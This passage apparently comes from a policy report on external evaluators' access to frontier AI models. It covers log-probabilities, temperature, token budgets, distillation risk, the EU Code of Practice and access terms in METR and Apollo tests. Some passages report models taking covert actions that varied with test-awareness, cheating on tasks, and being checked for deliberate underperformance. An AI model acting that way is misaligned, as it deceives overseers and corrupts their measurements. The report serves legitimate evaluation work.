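This argument fits the public interface well, but it depends on how much data probabilities would save, and nobody has published that figure for a leading model. The experiment by Hong and colleagues shows that a better text-based method can outperform probabilities with fewer samples, so withholding probabilities protects less as such methods improve.

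It is plausible that developers withhold log-probabilities to prevent distillation, but they have said little publicly to support this beyond Anthropic's explanation for encrypting Claude's reasoning. Anthropic's February announcement promised changes that would make outputs less useful to anyone trying to copy its models, but did not mention log-probabilities. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) mentions log-probabilities as something a developer may restrict, but the risk it cites is that they could reveal the model's architecture.

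### What an evaluation could leak

An evaluator needs far fewer probabilities than someone distilling a model. A 200-question multiple-choice test requires the probabilities of four letters per question, or 800 in total. Even the experiment by Jones and colleagues, which scored 1.9 million prompts, measured the probabilities of only 19 sentences. A student model trained on those probabilities would learn the sentences, which are dangerous, but very little else.

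An evaluation can produce enough text to be useful for distillation. A hacking evaluation with 200 tasks and 20 attempts at each produces 4,000 transcripts. If each attempt takes 250 requests, that makes a million exchanges, more than six times as many as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. The transcripts would show a leading model using tools through long tasks, which is what Moonshot and MiniMax allegedly wanted. Small collections can also be useful. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) trained its student models on just 4,000 replies.

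A developer worried about distillation should therefore first protect the transcripts of long tasks, which evaluators already receive. It could also limit text and log-probabilities separately, giving an evaluator a large allowance of text and a small one of log-probabilities. The evaluator wouldn't lose much, because log-probabilities add little to hacking tests.

An honest evaluator may still be careless or be hacked. Hurel and colleagues note that Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. In August 2025, attackers stole access credentials from a chatbot provider and used them to take large amounts of its customers' data. Someone who stole an evaluator's credentials might reach an unreleased model. The thief could copy the model's text even without access to log-probabilities, but log-probabilities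 would make each stolen reply more useful.

### The RUSI study's risk ratings

Hurel and colleagues wrote their study for RUSI with funding from Google. They held three workshops in late 2025 and consulted 39 experts, including some from AI companies. The resulting Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to each security risk. "High" means an attack would be much harder without the access, "medium" means the access helps meaningfully, and "low" means its contribution is limited or indirect.

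Logits belong to a category called "query and inference", along with final answers, reasoning and refusal patterns. The table compares this category with read access to the model's internals, such as its weights.

| Risk | Query and inference, including logits | Reading the model's internals |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft, including distillation | Medium | High |
| Reconstructing how the model was made | Low | Medium |
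| Tampering with the model | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Bypassing safeguards | High | Medium |
| Use of the model to cause harm | Medium | Medium |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | Medium |
| Access that outlasts the evaluation | Medium | Not applicable |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that query and inference access is one of the two types of access with the lowest overall risk. This supports evaluators' case for access. It is more notable because Google funded the work, and a developer has more reason to exaggerate these risks than to play them down.

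However, the ratings don't isolate logits. The matrix gives one rating for the whole category, so it doesn't show a developer how much the risk would rise if an evaluator's account also had log-probabilities. The one "high" rating, for bypassing safeguards, applies to anyone who can send prompts. The text of the study does distinguish final answers (AL1) from logits (AL2) by depth of access. Hurel and colleagues also describe their ratings as indicative and open to revision, and some of the threats as hypothetical.

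### Safeguards and their cost in measurement

Contracts are the simplest protection. Hurel and colleagues suggest clauses on intellectual property, a duty to destroy data and a strict ban on "distillation-style" logging during an evaluation. A ban on training with the data would not affect an evaluator's work, but a ban on logging could seriously hinder it, because evaluators need to keep outputs to find grading errors, answer challenges and compare later models. A contract could instead allow storage for a fixed period on approved systems. A contract would not prevent theft, so the developer would still need measures such as credentials that expire automatically.

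Rate limits slow bulk copying, but they also slow outside evaluations, some much more than others. If a developer allowed 10,000 scored prompts a day, the full experiment by Jones and colleagues would take 190 days, while a forecast from 900 prompts for each of the 19 substances would take two days. A single limit on all tokens would be much worse for evaluators than a limit on log-probabilities, because it would also restrict long attempts and repeated ones.

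Returning probabilities for only the most likely tokens is a poor compromise. It hides rare tokens, which an evaluator may be looking for, and still gives a distiller most of what it wants. In the Australian example, two tokens hold 91% of the probability. Distillers often keep only the most likely tokens anyway to save storage, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), and *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) describes a standard method that uses only those. It would be better to let evaluators name the tokens they need, such as the four answer letters on a multiple-choice test.

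For longer answers, the developer could score a passage on its own servers and return only the passage's total log-probability. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this would replace the 20 million numbers in the full logits for a 200-token passage with a single number. The evaluator could still measure how likely the exact passage is, or calculate its perplexity, but would lose the value for each token and so could not see where in a dangerous answer the model assigns low probability.

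A passage's total log-probability is also a weak training signal. Hong and colleagues tested whether the teacher's log-likelihood could distinguish the student's correct mathematics answers from its wrong ones. Correct answers scored higher than wrong ones only 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. A copier who rewarded a student for high totals on those problems would often have rewarded mistakes. Per-token scores are more useful to a copier because they show which steps the teacher would have taken. A developer that returns them should therefore limit how many passages an evaluator can submit.

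Another drawback of scoring on the developer's servers is that the developer sees the questions. Bucknall and colleagues point out that test questions can end up in training data, which ruins the test, and that questions about weapons or hacking may themselves be dangerous. They cite this problem as the reason OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" version of the ARC-AGI test and not the fully secret one. An evaluator might therefore hold back its best questions, and the developer would get a less informative result.

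### Confidential computing

Confidential computing could keep both the questions and the model private. It uses a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the company running the machine should not be able to read it. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software in the enclave. After the evaluator and the developer each check that fingerprint, the evaluator uploads the questions and the developer uploads the model. Once both approve the code, the enclave runs it and releases only the results they agreed on.

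*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, adds two parts to the enclave. A standard interface would give evaluators measurements from inside the model without exposing its weights, and a controlled exit would limit how much information leaves. The underlying hardware is ready, according to the proposal, but the interface still has to be built and tested.

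Log-probabilities should be among the easier measurements to support. A program inside the enclave could use the full logits, at any temperature, and send out only the final figures. The test's usefulness would depend on which figures are allowed out. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of answering one of 200 dangerous questions correctly and almost no chance on the others. If only the average may leave, the evaluator sees 0.2% and misses the one serious result. Releasing one probability per question would reveal it, and 200 numbers are far too few to copy a model or work out its width.

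Early trials have been small. In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran one with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, as the AI Security Institute was then called. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the evaluation took less than two hours once it was set up. The trial used GPT-2, a model from 2019, and five rows of biology data.

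In August 2026, Google announced a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller commercial models, on secret questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up, which ran on a single graphics chip. Staff at AVERI, an AI auditing institute, graded the outputs of one test themselves, so an enclave doesn't have to limit evaluators to summary scores.

The pilot did not achieve full mutual secrecy. Some of Google's code was proprietary and could not be inspected, which AVERI knew and accepted. Google also owned the model, provided the cloud computers and ran the service that verified the enclave, so the evaluators still had to trust the company they were hiding their questions from. Larger models would need many linked machines.

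The extra computing time is modest. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, by McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), puts the usual slowdown at 5% to 7%. Their company, Tinfoil, sells this kind of service. In a test on a model with about 744 billion parameters, the slowdown reached 33% when evaluators also recorded the model's internal activity, mainly because the recording software prevented a common way of speeding up the chips. Log-probabilities are part of the model's normal calculation and shouldn't need such recording. If cost rose in proportion to running time, a $40,000 evaluation would cost at most $2,800 more at the usual rate.

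Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now delay such evaluations more than computing does. Evaluators who get a model less than a week before its release would need to agree with the developer in advance on the code and the permitted outputs, and reuse them for each new model. A scoring service for a few named evaluators needs much less preparation, and a developer that already calculates log-probabilities could offer one now for questions the evaluator is willing to reveal.

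## The EU Code of Practice on logits and test-time compute

European Union rules limit developers' freedom to decide which of these controls evaluators get. The AI Act requires companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in the EU to evaluate them for "systemic" risks, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A Code of Practice, which independent experts completed in July 2025, describes one way to meet that duty and mentions both logits and test-time compute. Since August 2026, the European Commission, which enforces these rules, has also been able to demand access for its own tests.

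### Who has signed

The Code is voluntary. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the rules on evaluations. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba is on the list, and Meta declined to sign, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026).

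A company that doesn't sign the Code must still obey the Act, but can show compliance in other ways. Signing brings less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Commission could still find a signatory non-compliant, because the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### What the chapter promises evaluators

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out the main requirements in three appendices to its Safety and Security chapter.

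Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation techniques to minimise the risk of under-elicitation, and its examples include adapting test-time compute and rate limits. Signatories must also at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in each risk scenario. The UK AI Security Institute's 50-million-token hacking attempts cost only about $10 each on average, so a signatory that stopped every attempt at 2.5 million tokens would struggle to show that it had matched a criminal's abilities.

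Appendix 3.4 lists what an evaluation team needs, including "adequate" access to the model, an adequate compute budget and enough time. It gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. Appendix 3.5 extends these requirements to independent external evaluators. Signatories must involve such evaluators unless the new model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

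| Control | How the chapter treats it |
|---|---|
| Token budget | Appendix 3.4 requires enough compute for "sufficiently long" runs |
| Number of attempts | Appendix 3.4 requires enough compute for parallel runs and re-runs |
| Reasoning effort | Not named, but a form of test-time compute, which Appendix 3.2 gives as an example |
| Logits | Appendix 3.4 includes them "as appropriate" |
| Temperature, top-p and top-k | Not named |

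The Code's glossary makes some of these promises stricter than they appear. It defines "including" as introducing the minimum a term requires. Since an adequate compute budget is one "including" long runs and re-runs, a budget that allows only one short attempt per task falls below the minimum. The words "as appropriate" give signatories more room to refuse access to logits. But the glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, so a signatory should not refuse just because it prefers to keep logits private. It would have to argue that the evaluation doesn't need them. That argument is easy to make for a long hacking task, but much harder for a test of how likely thousands of prompts are to produce one dangerous sentence.

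The Code also doesn't specify which outputs an evaluator would receive. It accepts "other forms of raw model outputs" in place of logits, so a signatory might offer only a short list of log-probabilities. But the Code is better read as requiring outputs that suit the test, because Appendix 3.4 requires access adequate "to conduct the model evaluations". On that reading, an evaluator who needs to measure the probability a model assigns to a given sentence could ask for the log-probability of each token in it.

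The glossary does not define "adequate", which gives signatories their greatest discretion. It defines "appropriate" to include anything from best practice to methods beyond the state of the art, the range that Charnock and colleagues matched to their three access levels. Best practice depends on what providers of these models accept as the best method, so if none of them gives outside evaluators logits, each can say that withholding them is normal. The standard for elicitation is higher, since Appendix 3.2 requires at least the state of the art. An evaluator therefore has a stronger case for a large token budget than for logits.

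### Whether the text covers temperature

The best argument that the Code entitles external evaluators to change the temperature relies on reading its appendices together. External evaluators carry out evaluations under all of Appendix 3, including its duty to minimise under-elicitation, and Appendix 3.4 entitles them to the access they need for this. Temperature can affect how many problems a model solves, as the Codex experiment showed, so an evaluator who needs to change it to find a capability should be able to. The list of techniques in Appendix 3.2 does not rule this out, because it begins with "such as" and other techniques can qualify.

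The chapter also requires evaluations to be reproducible, which it defines as getting consistent results under the same conditions. It mentions disclosing a test's "environmental parameters" as one way to show that results are sound. Temperature is plausibly one of those parameters, which supports telling evaluators what temperature the developer used, even if they can't change it.

A signatory could reasonably reply that a test at the fixed temperature matches a criminal who uses its public interface, since that criminal can't change the temperature either. This reply fails if the risk scenario involves stolen weights, because a thief could choose any setting. Matching the attacker is also only the minimum, and the Code's definition of elicitation refers to the full range of capabilities that people can likely attain.

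On balance, the text covers temperature when changing it would materially affect the result. An evaluator would have to argue each time that it would. Adding one word to Appendix 3.4 would have avoided that argument, which is hard to make because the evidence that a fixed temperature of 1 hides much is fairly weak.

### Rate limits and changes after release

The chapter's Appendix 3.2 suggests adapting rate limits so that a test doesn't underestimate the model, while Appendix 4.3 recommends rate limits on output to stop anyone from smuggling out the weights of an unreleased model.

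These aims conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Each token of text carries at most about 17 bits, so a hacking evaluation that produces 4 billion tokens could leak at most about 8 gigabytes, or 0.4% of the size of the weights. At two bytes per logit, full logits would reach 2 terabytes, the size of the weights, after only 10 million tokens. A signatory can therefore let evaluators generate a lot of text while tightly restricting access to full logits. Signatories may also replace a listed security measure with another that achieves the same objective.

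Under the chapter, signatories must send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a Model Report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable. They must update the report if that explanation no longer holds, for example because running the model for longer, with more inference compute (test-time compute), has materially changed its capabilities. If a company tested a model at "high" effort and later added a "max" level that let the model complete much harder attacks, the company would have to finish a new assessment before offering that level to customers.

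A separate clause requires signatories to give an adequate number of evaluators "adequate free access" after release to the most capable version of the model on the market, including its chains of thought (its written reasoning) where available. "Free" probably means without charge, which would address one of academic researchers' main complaints. But the clause does not mention logits or how many tokens an evaluator may use.

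### The dispute over evaluator access

External testing was controversial from the start. The Decoder reported in *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* that the first draft, from late 2024, called for independent experts to test the riskiest models before release. The AI Act did not require this. When the second draft appeared that December, CCIA, a technology trade association, complained in *EU’s GPAI Code* (2024) that lawmakers had explicitly rejected mandatory third-party assessment during negotiations on the Act.

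*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* makes the most specific objection to the access terms. The two-page paper doesn't name its author, but the German parliament's lobby register lists it under Microsoft's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025). Microsoft's German subsidiary sent it to the economics ministry on 10 February 2025. Microsoft objected to giving evaluators compute budgets, engineering support and "non-restrictive" access on request, saying that this went far beyond current norms. It preferred to include methods that need less access, such as rewards for outsiders who report faults.

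A week later, Google complained more broadly that mandatory third-party assessments could expose intellectual property and create bottlenecks. The complaint appears in its *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, sent to the finance ministry and registered under *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025).

Microsoft commented again in April in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*. It asked the drafters to make external assessment optional and to drop the emphasis on grey-box access, white-box access and compute for assessors. It argued that the Act lets companies choose between internal and external testing, that qualified assessors are scarce, and that the science of evaluation is too young for fixed rules. It said companies should be encouraged to use outside assessors when a model poses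 additional risks, the company lacks the expertise to assess them, and qualified assessors are available.

The final text gave the companies part of what they wanted. It changed "non-restrictive" access to "adequate" access, and its exemptions for similarly safe models and failed searches for evaluators resemble two of Microsoft's three conditions. But the Code kept external evaluation even for companies with plenty of in-house expertise, and it kept the references to logits and compute. Microsoft and Google both signed it.

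Microsoft's legal argument was stronger against a binding rule than against a voluntary code, since a company that prefers internal testing can decline to sign. The shortage of assessors is a real problem, but the exemption for companies that search for an assessor and fail to find one addresses it. Google's concern about intellectual property is reasonable for full logits, which can reveal a model's width, but it is a poor reason to refuse a larger token budget, which reveals nothing about the model's design.

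### What signatories report doing

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, compared eight developers' disclosures about their elicitation with the requirements of Appendix 3.2. In a companion table, it used published documents and a company survey to compare the access that outside evaluators received. The table combines the results for the four developers that have signed the chapter.

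| Developer and model | Test-time compute in the developer's own tests | Longest access for an outside evaluator | Limits on the evaluator's usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Flexible token limits in hacking tests; pass@5 in a virology test | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Pass@12 in hacking tests | 2 to 3 weeks | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 attempts in hacking tests | 3 to 5 weeks | Higher than for customers, but capped |
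| xAI, Grok 4 | None reported | More than 5 weeks | Higher than for customers, but capped |

The other four developers, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, reported nothing about test-time compute. None of the eight mentioned giving evaluators logits.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google adjust test-time compute, but they make too few attempts to find rare successes reliably. If a model solves a hacking task 2% of the time, 12 attempts have only a 22% chance of including a success. The Code's security rules describe one kind of attacker as a team of about ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million. At about $10 per attempt, such a team could afford tens of thousands of attempts. Signatories don't have to plan their elicitation around that description, but it shows that a serious attacker could make far more than a dozen attempts.

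The longest access OpenAI gave outside evaluators was shorter than the 20 business days the Code suggests. GPT-5 came out only days after the Act's obligations took effect, so OpenAI had little time to adapt. Grok 4 and the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that outsiders tested predate the Code. The comparison is therefore better evidence of companies' initial practices than of their current compliance.

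Companies may also do more than they disclose publicly. A Model Report must explain how the company elicited the model's capabilities and what access and resources its own testers and outside evaluators received. The AI Office can therefore compare what the two groups received, but the public usually can't, because signatories only have to publish a summary, and only where it is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

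### The Commission's own power to test

The European Commission may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, according to *Article 92*, its online copy of that part of the AI Act. It may do this to check a company's compliance when the documents it has requested are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. Article 92 applies to companies whether or not they signed the Code. Refusing access can lead to a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

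Article 92 mentions access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means", but leaves much unclear. In March 2026 the Commission published a draft regulation with more detail, including a right to every level of access that the company's employees have. According to PPC Land, the Dutch business association AI & Partners objected that this standard would vary from company to company, and wanted the Commission to ask only for necessary and proportionate access.

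The Commission adopted the final version, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, on 20 July 2026. It came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Under the regulation, access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives and may include, but isn't limited to, employee-level access. This wording answers part of the objection, and it means a company can't narrow the Commission's access by giving its own staff fewer controls.

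The regulation gives the Commission several ways to obtain logits and control temperature and reasoning effort, though it doesn't name any of the three. With the model's weights and suitable computers, the Commission could calculate every logit and use any sampling settings. With employee-level access, it could use the same controls as the company's own testers. Companies must also remove technical constraints that "materially impede" an appropriate evaluation. A limit of one attempt per task would almost certainly count as one, but a temperature fixed at 1 might not, unless the Commission could show that it changed the results.

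The regulation is more specific about speed. It lets the Commission set a minimum throughput, which determines how many attempts it can make in a given time. An evaluation with 200 hacking tasks, 100 attempts per task and a million tokens per attempt would use 20 billion tokens. Finishing it in four weeks, running continuously, would take about 500,000 tokens a minute. The Commission could put that figure in its request, along with the effort level, token budget and log-probabilities it needs. This would be safer than relying on the general wording, because a company could hardly claim to have misunderstood.

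The Commission may also order a company to switch off logging of the Commission's tests, to the extent that confidentiality requires. This would help keep dangerous or secret questions out of the company's records.

In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) asked for evaluation periods that reflect a model's complexity and risk, and for published summaries of the findings. The adopted regulation requires neither. If the Commission finds that a larger token budget makes a model much more dangerous, other evaluators may never learn which settings the Commission used.

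The new powers also belong only to the Commission and the experts it appoints. An independent evaluator that a company invites to test a model before release still depends on the Code's commitment to "adequate" access or, if the company hasn't signed the Code, on whatever access the company agrees to give.

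## Evaluation guidance and the settings evaluators have received

A company that invites evaluators to test a model sets the terms, and outsiders learn those terms only if someone publishes them. Since 2025, researchers, governments and OpenAI have issued guidance on what evaluation reports should disclose. The guidance covers many of the settings that affect a score but does not give evaluators the right to change them, and recent reports often omit these settings.

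### OpenAI's advice on budgets

In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (29 May 2026), OpenAI recommends setting the budget for a test according to the claim the test should support. To show what a model can do, evaluators should give it the tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have. To compare models, they should use a fixed budget. In a test of safeguards, the budget should match the attacker's, since too small a budget can miss a workable attack and too large a one can exaggerate the danger.

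OpenAI wants reports on agents to state the reasoning setting and the budget, including turns, tokens, attempts, running time and cost. It also wants them to give the expected cost per success where possible, a measure Irregular used for its cyber challenges. Evaluators may leave out details for security or confidentiality reasons.

OpenAI says that if a score is still rising at the largest feasible budget, the report should call the score a lower bound. For example, if a model solves 30% of a set of hacking tasks with 5 million tokens and 38% with 10 million, and the evaluator can go no further, the report should say that the model can solve at least 38%. OpenAI also calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure". By that standard, a developer causes a measurement failure when its own limits lower a score.

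OpenAI mentions neither log-probabilities nor temperature in its guidance. Leaving out log-probabilities does little harm, because the advice is mainly about long tasks with tools, where they add little. Omitting temperature is harder to defend. OpenAI defines a test's "configuration" as the exact system and conditions, which would include temperature, but an evaluator working through the list of details to report could easily miss it. OpenAI may have left it out because its own models don't accept a temperature setting while they reason. But OpenAI hopes to influence national and international standards, which will also apply to models that do accept one.

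### Government guidance and the STREAM standard

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. In its July 2026 guidance, the Network asks evaluators to document their temperature, top-p and top-k and to justify their choices. It also asks them to report reasoning effort alongside the results, and to record how many times they ran each question and which settings they tried and discarded. The Network leaves most questions about agents to other documents, so the guidance offers little on token budgets.

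Much of this advice builds on NIST AI 800-2, a document from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the first public draft until 31 March 2026, and the Network was still citing that draft in July. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the practices are voluntary.

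The Network follows NIST's principle that results should be comparable across models. This can conflict with elicitation, because settings that suit one model may limit the performance of another. The Network addresses this by grading every model's outputs the same way but letting the settings differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do.

The Network suggests that evaluators try out settings on 70% to 80% of the questions and use the rest only for the final score, so that they don't tune the settings to the test. With 200 questions, an evaluator might tune on 150 and keep 50. Trying three temperatures at each of four effort levels on those 150 questions would take 1,800 answers. At 10,000 tokens per answer and $10 per million tokens, that would cost $180. Many evaluators could afford this, but they can do it only if the developer lets them change both settings. The split makes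 the final score less precise. A score of 50% on 50 questions has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, compared with 3.5 on all 200.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Each item has a minimum and a higher level that earns full credit. The minimum for elicitation includes describing how the evaluator sampled answers, for example with best-of-n. Full credit also requires reporting the limits on time or tokens and the sampling parameters, such as temperature. Full credit on a separate item requires reporting the number of runs. If details are too sensitive to publish, the developer can show them to an independent body, which then vouches for them in the report.

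In an example report from McCaslin and colleagues, a fictional evaluator draws five answers per question, keeps the best, and draws up to three more if the score is low. If each answer has a 10% chance of being right, the model gets 41% of the questions right with five answers and 57% with eight. A reader who saw only the 57% would greatly overestimate how often the model answers correctly on a single attempt. The example doesn't give a temperature, which a report needs for full credit.

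The table compares the three documents.

| Setting | OpenAI | International Network | STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | State it | Report it with the results | Part of a general duty to describe elicitation |
| Token budget | State it, with turns, time and cost | Refers readers to the UK AI Security Institute's work | State the limit, for full credit |
| Number of attempts | State it | Run several and document the number | State the number of runs, for full credit |
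| Temperature, top-p and top-k | Not mentioned | Document and justify | State sampling parameters, for full credit |
| Log-probabilities | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not among the elicitation criteria |

### Reporting a setting and controlling it

A duty to report settings doesn't give an evaluator the right to choose them. Suppose a developer allows tests only at low effort, with one attempt per task and a million tokens per attempt. The model solves 4% of the tasks, and the evaluator publishes the score and every setting. The report could earn full credit for elicitation under STREAM, which, as McCaslin and colleagues point out, covers the quality of the reporting and not of the evaluation. But nobody would know what the model could do at maximum effort with 20 attempts.

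Readers can seldom work out what a model would have scored without a restriction on its settings. Raising GPT-6 Astra's effort from low to maximum on ARC-AGI-3 more than tripled its score in one set-up and barely changed it in the other. A reader who knows only that a test ran at low effort therefore can't tell whether the restriction hid most of the model's ability or almost none of it. Token limits are a partial exception, because an evaluator can record when each success came and show whether the score was still rising at the limit, though not where it would have levelled off.

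Calling the score a lower bound doesn't solve this problem. "At least 4%" is accurate whether the model could solve 5% of the tasks or 60%, and a developer deciding whether to release the model needs to know which.

The best argument for relying on reporting is that it takes only a few lines, reveals very little, and lets readers tell a restricted test from a thorough one. A developer that expects the limits it sets to become public may also offer better terms. But reports usually appear at or after release, too late to supply the missing measurement for the release decision.

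Evaluators need some control over the settings to follow the Network's advice. They can't justify a temperature that the interface imposed or tune an effort level that the developer fixed.

Evaluators who control the settings also need to report them, or other teams couldn't interpret or repeat the results. But evaluators can report only what they know. If a provider applies a top-p limit or runs a compressed version of the model without telling the evaluator, the evaluator's list of settings will be incomplete. A reporting duty therefore needs to cover developers as well as evaluators.

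### What evaluators received, from o3 to Claude Opus 5.5

METR has repeatedly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It accepts no payment for this work, but companies have provided access and tokens, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR lists its test of o3 and o4-mini, published in April 2025, as a partnership with OpenAI.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had unusually deep access to o3 in a separate project with OpenAI. Apollo's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes how researchers edited the model's reasoning during tests. When they removed passages in which o3 speculated that it was being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, and when they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Evaluators with standard black-box access couldn't have run this experiment at any temperature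 or token budget, because they can't edit a model's reasoning.

METR used another AI model to review the reasoning of GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the review exposed many cases of cheating and helped show that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether METR's results could be misleading. METR's report was unclear about which version of GPT-5 it had tested. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, METR's Lucas Sato confirmed that it was gpt-5-thinking and agreed that the report should have specified this.

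OpenAI says METR and Apollo Research have been able to read its models' reasoning in evaluations since GPT-5. This access can change how an evaluator interprets a result. In a test of GPT-5.5, Apollo Research led the model to believe that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, which was reassuring, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test.

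METR's later reports on OpenAI models vary widely in detail. The table compares its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol, from June 2026.

| Term of access | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | Not stated | Not stated |
| Token limit per attempt | 32 million | Not stated |
| Number of runs | 385 on two main task sets | Not stated |
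| Rate limits | Not stated | Not stated |
| Temperature | Not stated | Not stated |
| Visible reasoning | Yes | Yes |
| Log-probabilities | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Length of access | Two weeks | Not stated |

METR may have had some of the controls marked "not stated", but readers cannot tell.

The limit of 32 million tokens was the highest METR had used, partly because OpenAI's Responses interface has no option to request several answers at once, so METR's software used more tokens for each action. For example, if the record of a task is 100,000 tokens long and the software needs three suggestions of 1,000 tokens each, one request for all three would use 103,000 tokens, while three separate requests would use 303,000. In that case, 32 million tokens would cover only as much work as 11 million on an interface with the option. The limit still seems to have been generous, since METR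 saw only modest gains beyond 5 million tokens.

The 385 runs average about four per task. This is reasonable for estimating a time horizon at a 50% success rate, METR's main measure, but so few runs would miss most rare successes.

METR had less time with the final model than "two weeks" suggests. It received an early version on 4 November and another on 7 November. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected the second version and that it should ideally repeat its tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. A promised testing period is therefore much less useful if the developer can replace or repair the model without restarting the period.

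METR could read this model's reasoning only through a separate connection without "zero data retention", so OpenAI could keep what METR sent. METR analysed the reasoning from 81 runs. None of them used tasks from HCAST, the set that supplied most of METR's longer software tasks, perhaps because METR didn't want OpenAI to keep copies of those tasks.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version, access to the raw reasoning, and a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The missing effort level matters because OpenAI introduced a "max" level with this model, along with an "ultra" mode that hands parts of a task to other agents. OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's summary, which appeared four weeks after OpenAI had asked outside evaluators to report reasoning settings and budgets.

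Cheating caused even more uncertainty than the missing settings. METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours if it counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. It considered none of these figures robust and based its conclusion partly on other scores from OpenAI. The settings would still be useful to later evaluators, because without them a team that finds less cheating won't know whether a different effort level explains the change.

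In September 2026, METR (2026) had API access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days, half the period the EU Code suggests. METR used five tasks, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft, and METR approved the final text.

Government institutes test unreleased models too. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, which describes the model's testing and safeguards, lists outside cyber evaluations by Irregular, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. The UK institute has published the token limits and number of attempts for several of its tests. For example, it gave Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens each.

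GPT-5.5 Pro is the same model as GPT-5.5, run with parallel test-time compute. OpenAI generally treats results for GPT-5.5 as strong evidence about the Pro version, but tests Pro separately when it thinks the setting could materially change the risk. An outside evaluator needs access to the Pro setting to run the same tests.

### Why reports leave settings out

Confidentiality explains some of the gaps in public reports. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted evidence, so readers know that important evidence is missing.

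Confidentiality is a less plausible explanation for missing effort levels and token limits. METR could freely publish any part of its OpenAI evaluations that relied only on public information. The effort levels customers can choose are public, and a token limit that METR set itself reveals nothing about the model's design. Sato's list of redactions from the GPT-5 report covers details of the checklist, some long extracts of reasoning, and context about an interim report. The list doesn't mention the name of the version tested, so METR probably forgot to put that name in the report.

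Evaluators would fill most of these gaps by adding one line to each report. It would list the effort level, token limit, attempts per task, temperature, rate limit and dates of access, and whether they could see the model's reasoning and log-probabilities. They should also name any control they requested and didn't get, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the developer refused or the evaluator never asked.

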